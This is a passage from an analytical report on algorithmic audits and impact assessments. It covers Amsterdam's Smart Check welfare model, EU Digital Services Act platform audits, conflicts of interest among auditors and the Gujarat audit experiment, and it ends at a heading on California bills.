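In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

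Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Its account of performance is hard to reconcile with that of Lighthouse Reports, which relied on totals the city calculated for it. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks, since a pilot of this size could easily fail to settle the question. Suppose it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women. The number for women is 22% higher, but z is only about 1.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in the actual pilot could have been statistically significant if the model wrongly flagged many more people than in this example.

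Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the model's threshold, which the city had probably set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended that the city stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted perhaps another year of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council endorsed his decision the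 following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Which step changed the outcome?

Smart Check ended because of its pilot and because an elected official was willing to enforce a condition about discrimination. The written assessments had not stopped the project, and objections from the people it would affect had changed its variables but not stopped it either. The bias test of May 2022 had led the city to change the model.

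A compliance auditor could have made the same measurement as the pilot. But an auditor who had checked the reweighted model before the pilot, using the city's definition of fairness and its nationality groups, would probably have passed it. An auditor under a law like New York's would also have had no power to end the project after learning that the bias had returned.

The case also shows how a bias measurement can displace the question of whether to use a system at all. The Participation Council and de Zwart thought the project was unjustified whatever the results of the bias tests. If the pilot had produced equal error rates, the city would presumably have continued without answering their objections. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that such questions are "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The city council learned of the pilot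 only in the month it was due to begin.

Stopping Smart Check had its own drawbacks, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose screening its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city had tested the caseworkers alongside the model and knew about their bias, but applied its condition only to the model. It promised a report on human bias and then postponed it several times.

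### Measured impacts and actual harms

Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors construct "impacts". To compare effects and act on them, assessors need a measure that different parties can agree on, which they use as a proxy for the harm. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate the pollutants in a river, but the harm to people is illness or the loss of somewhere to swim. Connecting the pollutants to those harms may take a chemist, a doctor and a psychologist.

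There can be a wide gap between the impacts an assessment lists and the harms people experience. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused it of playing a key part in the violence that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression but, according to Metcalf and colleagues, did not mention the refugee crisis.

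Smart Check had a milder version of the problem. The city counted every wrongful flag equally, whether it led to a quick paperwork check or to a home visit and a late payment. A late payment matters much more to someone with no savings. The measure was still useful because it revealed a real disparity that the city could correct. The danger was treating equality on that one measure as proof that the model was harmless.

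Checking whether an assessment has covered the harms requires a list of them, but making that list requires an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this underlying difficulty the "assessor's regress". They propose that experts from several fields, the people affected and a body with power over the project agree on what to measure and keep revising the measures. This should catch more harms, but it assumes that the parties can agree, and in Amsterdam the Participation Council stopped engaging after six months.

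### When firms turn assessment into paperwork

Selbst is concerned with private companies, which have the expertise to assess their own systems but also a reason to avoid finding problems. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that when an employment law is ambiguous, companies decide what compliance looks like and set up offices, training and policies to match. Courts may then accept these as evidence of compliance, even if the workplace is no fairer. Selbst expects the same to happen with impact assessments, because a law that relies on open questions has to be somewhat ambiguous. Fixed questions would be easier to enforce, but they would have the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire.

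Environmental law supports his pessimism. In 1980 the US Supreme Court treated the National Environmental Policy Act as essentially procedural, so an agency had to consider environmental damage but did not have to choose the less damaging option.

Selbst still thinks assessments are worth requiring. He expects them to improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance", but even a reluctant company would leave records that could help legislators write more specific rules. A lawyer could also use the records in a discrimination case to show that an employer had known of a fairer model and rejected it. That seems right as long as the records are candid, but the prospect of such a lawsuit gives companies a reason to make them vague.

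Reformers have four main remedies for empty paperwork, and Amsterdam tried versions of all of them.

Public participation gives assessors knowledge they lack. Selbst notes that community groups often don't have the money or the technical and legal expertise to take part, and that nobody has settled who should represent them. Amsterdam explained the model in detail to a standing council and received specific advice. The council could only advise, so it influenced the list of variables but not the decision to go ahead.

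Publication lets outsiders check the work. Lighthouse Reports could discover the problem with parents because Amsterdam released its code and ran tests on request. For companies with trade secrets to protect, Selbst suggests that regulators could read the full assessments and publish what they learn. But publication does not guarantee accuracy. The Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do "on almost all sensitive characteristics".

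Outside review depends on the reviewer and the brief. Deloitte approved Smart Check and de Zwart opposed it.

The last remedy is the power to refuse approval. Metcalf and colleagues consider something like it essential, arguing that an assessment produces no accountability unless it goes to a body that can order changes or provide redress. Amsterdam's experience supports this view, but it is only one case, and a favourable one because the official who could refuse approval was answerable to voters. A company's head of product has less reason to cancel a profitable system. For private firms, a regulator would have to hold this power and have enough staff to read what companies send it.

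Selbst describes a financial incentive in environmental law. A full assessment is expensive, but agencies can avoid it if their project follows practices that have already proved acceptable. An AI law could work similarly, letting vendors save money by choosing a design with a good record. Even the burden of paperwork would then do some good, provided the regulator had judged the earlier designs correctly.

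### Who set the goal?

Ragnedda and Ruiu want assessors to examine the choices an organisation made before anyone built a model. They propose a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add it to existing assessments, procurement reviews and public registers instead of creating a new kind of audit. Their main example is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

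An impact assessment of Smart Check could examine how the city defined the problem and who stood to gain or lose, which a table of error rates does not show. The welfare department defined the problem as incorrect applications. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Both projects would use poor residents' data to make predictions about them, but the second would aim to pay more of them. The city stood to save €2.4 million a year, while any needless investigation would harm applicants.

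The proposal is less clear about what should happen once the questions are answered. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it, but a company could name the executive who set the goal, list who would gain and who would lose, and proceed as planned. Publishing the answers would at least let opponents know whom to argue with, but to change the result, somebody would also need the authority to reject the goal.

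### When an assessment is more than a check

An assessment adds most when the organisation can still decide not to use the system. Suppose the employer tests the résumé-scoring tool on last year's applications before signing a contract. It decides in advance not to buy the tool if more than a tenth of the people it hired and later rated highly would have scored below the cut-off. It also compares the tool with the cost of a second recruiter, and gives the decision to somebody other than the manager who proposed the purchase. The trial would not reveal good applicants whom the employer had rejected, but it could change whether the employer buys the tool.

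If the same employer fills in the same form after signing a three-year contract, "do not use it" is no longer a realistic answer, and the employer will respond to most of the listed harms with a training session or a notice on the website. A regulator who then checks only that the form is complete is doing a compliance audit of the paperwork.

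## What has happened in Europe, where platforms must do both?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose and to pay for an independent audit, which also covers the risk assessment. The auditor therefore has to either judge whether the platform assessed its risks well or settle for confirming that it followed a process. In the first two rounds, most auditors only confirmed that the platform had followed a process.

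### The yearly cycle

The strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them. It added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Each year, a designated platform must:

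1. Assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it (Article 34). These cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, and harms such as gender-based violence or damage to children's well-being.
2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35).
3. Hire an independent auditor and give it access to the relevant data (Article 37). For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor also recommends changes.
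4. Answer the recommendations in an "audit implementation report", giving reasons for any it rejects.
5. Publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response, minus confidential material (Article 42).

A platform must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order changes. It can accept binding commitments instead of a fine.

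Article 40 adds an outside check by giving researchers access to platforms' data, including non-public data that vetted researchers can request. But the detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025, after the second audit period had ended, so there is not yet much to audit.

### Failing overall with mostly good marks

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives results for the first two cycles.

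| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports counted | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 79% of the individual conclusions were positive, but 19 platforms still failed because a single negative conclusion led to a negative overall opinion. The only exceptions were Facebook and Instagram, whose auditor gave no overall opinion.

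Suppose an auditor reaches 50 conclusions about a platform, and each has an independent 6% chance of being negative. The chance that none is negative is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so about 95% of such platforms would have at least one negative conclusion and therefore fail overall. Yet on average only three of the 50 conclusions would be negative. Real failures cluster on particular platforms, but the example shows why the overall opinion is a poor way to tell platforms apart.

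X, formerly Twitter, is an exception. Its auditor reached no negative conclusions but still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

The 79% also doesn't measure safety, because it gives the duty to name a contact point for the authorities, which every platform fulfilled, the same weight as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. On mitigation, only seven of the 23 platforms received a positive conclusion. Ten received comments, two received a negative conclusion and four received no conclusion. The three percentages for individual conclusions also add up to 100%, so they appear to exclude every case in which an auditor reached no conclusion.

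KPMG sells these audits and performed several of them, so it has an interest in describing the system as steadily improving. Some of its figures also depend on its own choices. It inferred the overall opinion for three platforms whose auditors had not stated one. For Wikipedia and the pornography site Stripchat, the auditors gave one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in that article. This method may have exaggerated Wikipedia's change from the only platform without a negative conclusion in 2024 to the one with the highest share of them in 2025.

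The two audit cycles cannot be compared directly, because four platforms were new in 2025 and two had changed auditors. Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have been in the second cycle, but neither had published an audit by December 2025. The European Commission has separately preliminarily found that Temu failed to mitigate the risk of illegal products (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

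The audits did find some concrete failures. When someone reports illegal content, the platform has to tell them promptly what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier.

### The 2026 reports

Platforms began publishing the third set of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the main themes on December 1, when some reports were still missing. There is no full count of the opinions yet.

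Child safety dominates the latest risk assessments. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own procedures with them. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 get onto the platform and that criminals recruit children there. Generative AI now appears throughout the assessments, whereas most companies had treated it as an emerging threat in 2025. Google added the risk that people will use AI to think about suicide.

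Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that the checks could threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated its client non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but it could not force Pornhub to act.

Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping their users safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this represented, so a reader cannot tell whether TikTok is finding most of them.

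### Whose definition of compliance?

Many of the Act's duties use words that need defining. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what they took such words to require, but he found that EY, which audited Facebook, copied out the text of the law and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

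Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which would lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient. He found no instance of EY explaining why one of Facebook's definitions was inadequate.

This is the same weakness as in the forensic laboratories that judged DNA software against their own expectations, except that here a legislature has written a standard and the company decides what it means. If a platform gives itself 72 hours to answer and does so in 70, the auditor can truthfully report that it met the benchmark, but that finding is little help in judging whether 72 hours is fast enough.

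The Commission's rules for these audits are partly to blame, since they require auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that auditors have to interpret the law, because the Act requires them to assess compliance with it. He accepts that this would make audits more subjective but sees that as an advantage, because asking several parties with different perspectives can help them reach a consensus on what the law requires. That seems right for a new law, though the added subjectivity would make results harder to compare between platforms.

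### What the auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that depend on algorithms. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
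| Show no profiled advertisements to users it is reasonably certain are minors | Said it had validated how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted a contract that made the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

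The auditors checked the same duty in different ways. Opening Facebook's settings page would show that a control existed, but not whether using it changed Facebook's recommendations. Blocking the word "diabetes" does not stop an advertiser from reaching diabetics through their interest in glucose monitors. An auditor's honesty could also make a platform look worse. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok fared worse where its auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube got a positive conclusion for a validation that the published report did not substantiate.

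The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel, who found similar statements in audits by KPMG and Deloitte, calls this a white flag, since the possibility that an algorithm malfunctions is a reason to test it.

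EY also used small samples. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, its method was to examine 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and to test at least 15 more if it found an exception. If all 25 pass, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. A platform that mishandles 5% of complaints would have a 28% chance of passing with no exceptions. A sample this small may be enough to check a procedure that software performs identically every time, but not to check millions of varied decisions about what people can post.

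The accounting firms brought these methods with them. They worked under an international assurance standard, which has auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures being carried out and repeat some of those procedures themselves. Such checks suit a payroll system, which should work the same way next week, better than a recommender system, which may change because it keeps learning from its users.

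Solarova and colleagues would add tests with simulated users. In their example, one group of fake accounts represents users aged 14 to 17, and another represents users aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. Each account watches videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor counts the advertisements it is shown that relate to those interests. If the minors do not see significantly fewer of these than the adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

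This would come much closer to what children experience than a check of the settings page. But the conclusion goes too far, because a test with few accounts could miss a real difference by not finding it statistically significant. A platform might also show a gaming advertisement beside a gaming video without profiling anyone. The researchers acknowledge that audits with simulated users are hard to replicate and that fake users behave less naturally than real ones. They want such tests to supplement the existing audits, which can cover duties that no simulated user would encounter, such as organising compliance staff.

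### No opinion while the Commission investigates

In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. KPMG did the same for six provisions at TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen.

Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. He suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first cycle, auditors gave AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok no opinion on their risk duties for this reason.

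The auditors' argument has some merit, because a regulator can demand documents that a company would not volunteer. But an auditor never sees all the evidence, and it could still describe what it found and say what might change its conclusions. EY itself reported that Meta had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that permits the omissions.

The practice leaves the public with the least information about the duties that worry the regulator most. It can also last for years, because the Commission works slowly and companies can appeal. According to Scott and Jahangir, the Commission eventually fined one of the four platforms, AliExpress, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

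### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. This does not appear to have deterred X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, which was the only auditor in the first cycle to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not produce that assessment. FTI also criticised how X had treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider also whether leaving those posts up might increase the risk.

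These findings are more substantive than most of the others, though Albert notes that even FTI mainly described failures of procedure. FTI didn't measure how many people saw the borderline posts or what happened as a result.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. It said the Commission was still investigating, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second cycle, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. X therefore went from negative conclusions on its risk duties in 2024 to none in 2025 without adopting the recommendations.

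Albert sees the change as an attempt to start afresh with an auditor that X could expect to withhold its opinion. The sequence of events suggests this motive but does not prove it, since the Act lets companies change auditors and some other EU audit rules require them to. Either way, a reader who compared only the number of negative conclusions would think X had improved.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's "verified" badges misled users, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The fine did not cover systemic risk, so it doesn't show whether FTI's findings on that subject were correct.

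In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make children appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. It argues that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks should have helped to prevent this, and regards the Commission's investigation as a critical test of the Act.

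X acknowledges in its 2026 risk assessment that AI can make it cheaper to produce "synthetic intimate imagery". But Scott and Jahangir found that the assessment mostly covers images that people make elsewhere and then post on X. An auditor who checked only whether X had listed the risk would miss this gap. To notice it, the auditor would have to compare the assessment with what Grok had done.

### Three years of risk assessments

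Outside reviewers have criticised the platforms' own risk assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy group, studied those from 2023 to 2025 in *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026). EDRi's summary of the study, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, reports five major gaps and concludes that the assessments are unlikely, in their current form, to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. This conclusion concerns what outsiders can learn from the documents and does not show whether the platforms became more or less dangerous over those years.

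The first assessments varied greatly in how much evidence they contained. Sekwenz and colleagues single out Snapchat, which took a random sample of content every day to estimate how much broke the rules, and stated its margin of error. YouTube used a similar measure but did not give the sample size. Meta referred to "continuous testing" and gave few other details.

Even Snapchat's method works only for harms that a reviewer can recognise in a single post. It can't be used to estimate damage to an election, because a campaign of lawful posts may do more harm than a few illegal ones. For its first assessment, TikTok checked popular videos for election misinformation. Solarova and colleagues recount that in 2024 TikTok's recommendations, along with networks of fake accounts, appear to have helped a once-marginal candidate in Romania. A check of individual videos could easily miss accounts that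 were acting together. TikTok's first audit, published that year, gave no conclusion on whether the company had assessed or mitigated its systemic risks.

The law gives little guidance on how platforms should identify and document risks to fundamental rights, a task that Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) call "methodologically underspecified" in *Click, Branch, Audit*. They propose a decision tree with which an assessor goes through each part of a platform and judges which right it might affect, how severely, for how long and whether the effect is reversible. They developed it in workshops with experts and have tried it on invented users, so there is no evidence yet that it would lead a platform to find more risks. The assessor would at least have to record the reasons for each judgment, and an auditor could then dispute them.

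### What has changed so far

Clear cases of a platform redesigning a product because of an audit are hard to find. The best-documented changes followed questions from the Commission. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers use sensitive personal data to target people. By January 2026, KPMG counted 58 Commission requests for information, of which 15 had led to investigations. Systemic risk was the most common subject. Several platforms have also stopped showing any advertisements to minors to be sure of complying with the ban on profiling them, not necessarily because of an audit.

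Audits may deserve some credit for smaller corrections. In the first cycle, between 13% and 25% of conclusions about recommender systems were negative, depending on the duty, and in the second cycle none were. Platforms now do better at disclosing the main factors behind their recommendations, though many still don't explain how much weight each one has. This gives users better information but does not show that the recommendations are any safer, and some of the drop in negative conclusions may be due to auditors becoming more lenient. On content moderation, KPMG found limited evidence that short-term fixes last.

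The best argument for patience is that the disclosures are useful even when the audits are weak. HIIG's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* adopts the description of the Act as a "transparency machine", whose most pressing task is to show what platforms do. Holznagel could criticise Facebook's seven-violation threshold only because the audit had revealed it. Albert could see that X had rejected its auditor's advice because X had to publish its response. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators used the first reports to identify the most prominent recurring risks.

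Some of the first cycle's faults arose because the system was new. The auditors had no agreed benchmark for protecting minors until the Commission published its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but they say, for example, that a platform should not rely on users to state their own age, a practice EY had accepted at Meta. An auditor can now cite the guidelines instead of adopting the client's definition. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that the third cycle will also be broader, because it covers the new rules on researchers' access and, for platforms that have signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation.

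Some of these problems will need more than time to fix. The Commission could tell auditors to give conclusions during its investigations, but it had not done so when Albert wrote. A guideline on minors also does not define a risk to civic debate. Giving researchers access to internal data may matter more, because someone who has no contract with the platform could then compare its account of its risks with its own records. The audits could not show whether this works in practice because, according to KPMG, no researcher requested this access during the second audit period.

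## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire another firm next year if it dislikes the audit, so the auditor knows while writing the report that criticism could lose it the client. Employers in New York and platforms under the Digital Services Act both choose and pay their auditors, and the Act let X replace an auditor that had criticised it.

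Whether honesty pays depends on four quantities. Let q be the extra chance that a critical report costs the auditor the client, and V the profit the auditor expects from that client in future. Let b be the chance that somebody catches a false report, and L what the auditor then loses in fines, licences or reputation. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

b × L > q × V

Suppose the auditor of a hiring tool expects $100,000 in future profit from the vendor, and a critical report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely. Writing a critical report then costs the auditor $40,000 on average. If one false report in fifty is caught, and getting caught costs the auditor $200,000, a false report costs only $4,000 on average. Many auditors would be honest anyway, out of professional pride, but the vendor can look for a less honest one.

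Car owners seem to favour emissions testers who are likely to pass their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study did not assign competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods may explain some of these patterns.

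### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). From 2009 to 2011 they worked with the board on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the existing system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

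1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee negotiated with the factory.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon after the visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

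Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. This suggests that the rules, rather than differences between firms, caused the improvement.

The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories typically differ from one another). That is a modest effect, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The board could close a factory or cut off its electricity and water, and it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations, so truthful reports put the factories with the highest emissions at the greatest risk of these penalties.

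Random assignment and central payment brought q in the inequality close to zero, because a factory could no longer replace its auditor or withhold the fee. The repeat measurements raised b. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system received all the changes.

This experiment is still the strongest evidence that the design of an audit can reduce harm. Factories were randomly assigned to the new system, so the two groups should have been alike at the start, and the researchers measured emissions as well as checking the auditors' reports. The reports alone would have made pollution seem worse under the new system, because auditors began to disclose more of it.

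### Could the same reform work for algorithms?

It worked in Gujarat partly because pollution has an agreed measure. The law limits the weight of particulates in a cubic metre of gas, and a second team with the same instrument at the same chimney should get a similar figure. A large discrepancy is then good evidence that somebody made a mistake or lied.

Two auditors of a New York hiring tool who have the same applicant records should calculate the same impact ratio, so the city could repeat a sample of audits cheaply. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an auditor has less reason to falsify the ratio than auditors in Gujarat had to falsify pollution readings. An accommodating auditor can instead agree to use test data or records pooled from other employers, both of which the rule allows. Someone repeating the audit would notice this only if they also examined the choice of data.

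The risk from frontier AI is much harder to measure than the emissions from a chimney. Cotra doubts that anyone has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and adds that it is hard to bound that risk confidently even over a few months. If one evaluator calls a model's risk low and another calls it moderate, both may be honest, and a third team can't settle the disagreement by repeating a measurement. A regulator could still compare the two evaluators' test results and check that each reported them accurately.

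Assigning auditors at random also requires a supply of auditors who can do one another's work. Gujarat had many firms that could sample a chimney, but only a few organisations can investigate how a frontier model behaves during training. Even where there is no agreed measure and nobody can check the conclusions, a public body could still choose the evaluator and a common fund could pay it, as in Gujarat. The experiment doesn't show whether this would be enough without repeat checks.

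### Auditors for hire in New York

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, is the fullest account of how auditors work under Local Law 144. It draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, held between July and December 2023. The law defines an independent auditor as someone with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer hires the auditor, and the auditing fee does not count as a stake. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played, each with its own services.

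The law requires a table of ratios but no action on them. Auditors who want to reduce discrimination, or to be more useful to their clients, therefore have to do more than the law requires, and might advise on the design of a model, on company procedures or on the law. Such advice may well do more good than the ratios. But a firm that sells both audits and advice has a larger V in the inequality, because it could lose the advisory work too if the client dislikes the audit. It may also later have to audit a model that it helped to design.

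*Auditing Work* reports that auditors also had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They could not compel anyone to hand over records, and an auditor who insists on better data is more expensive and troublesome to hire than one who doesn't. An employer can also avoid an audit altogether by deciding that the law does not cover its tool, as most employers did.

The interviews have gaps. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. The large management consultancies were selling AI audits under other laws but not yet performing them in New York. Participants were also describing a trade in its first six months.

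Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. Very few respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The study recommends mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and some formal evaluation of auditors, possibly accreditation. The survey records what practitioners want, and many of them would gain customers if audits were mandatory, but the search for customers gives them no obvious motive to ask for more scrutiny of their own industry.

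### How audit washing happens

Audit washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. Goodman and Tréhu's German Marshall Fund paper gives the example of privacy assessments in the United States. When the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment, which compares the company's practices with its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period it had lost several court rulings, including some that suggested it had violated federal wiretapping law. The assessor may have answered the assigned question correctly, but a reader who took the result as evidence that Google respected privacy would have been badly misled.

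Auditors can also be severe with the company that pays them. In 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to examine its civil rights record. In their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, they described some of Facebook's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors showed the necessary independence. Murphy had a public reputation to protect and did not need Facebook's business in the way that a specialised auditing firm might.

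Goodman and Tréhu nonetheless use the case as a warning. The audit covered only the United States, although much of the criticism of Facebook concerned other countries, and it had no predetermined standard for what would count as failure. Many of its proposals resembled ones that Facebook had already made. If a company writes the brief, an independent auditor may report frankly on everything in it and still not examine the company's worst problem.

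### Accreditation, assignment or outsiders

Accreditation means a public or professional body decides who is competent to audit and can withdraw its approval. It would help with auditors such as the one who drew applicants' scores from a random-number function. It also raises L, because a dishonest auditor could lose the right to work. But it doesn't change q, since companies can still shop around among accredited auditors. Gujarat's auditors already needed the pollution board's certification under the old system, and they still reported 7% when the true figure was 59%.

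If a public body assigns auditors, companies no longer choose their own. They can still fund the audits by paying into a common fund instead of paying the auditor directly. But the body has to know enough about the systems to make sensible assignments, and an auditor chosen at random may know nothing about, say, speech recognition. Accreditation could first narrow the pool to qualified firms. Assignment suits audits of hiring tools well, because the calculation is standard and the firms that perform it are largely interchangeable.

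Protected access relies instead on researchers and journalists, who have no client to lose, so V is zero. They can investigate what nobody has commissioned, but they need a legal right to data and protection from lawsuits and blocked accounts. They are also the most likely to discover a harm that a standard leaves out. But outsiders choose their targets, and a famous chatbot will attract far more attention than a small vendor that screens warehouse workers. They may also be loyal to a funder or a cause. A legislator who wants every hiring tool examined every year will need assigned auditors, as well as outsiders to look for problems that fall outside the auditors' assignments.

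### California's two bills

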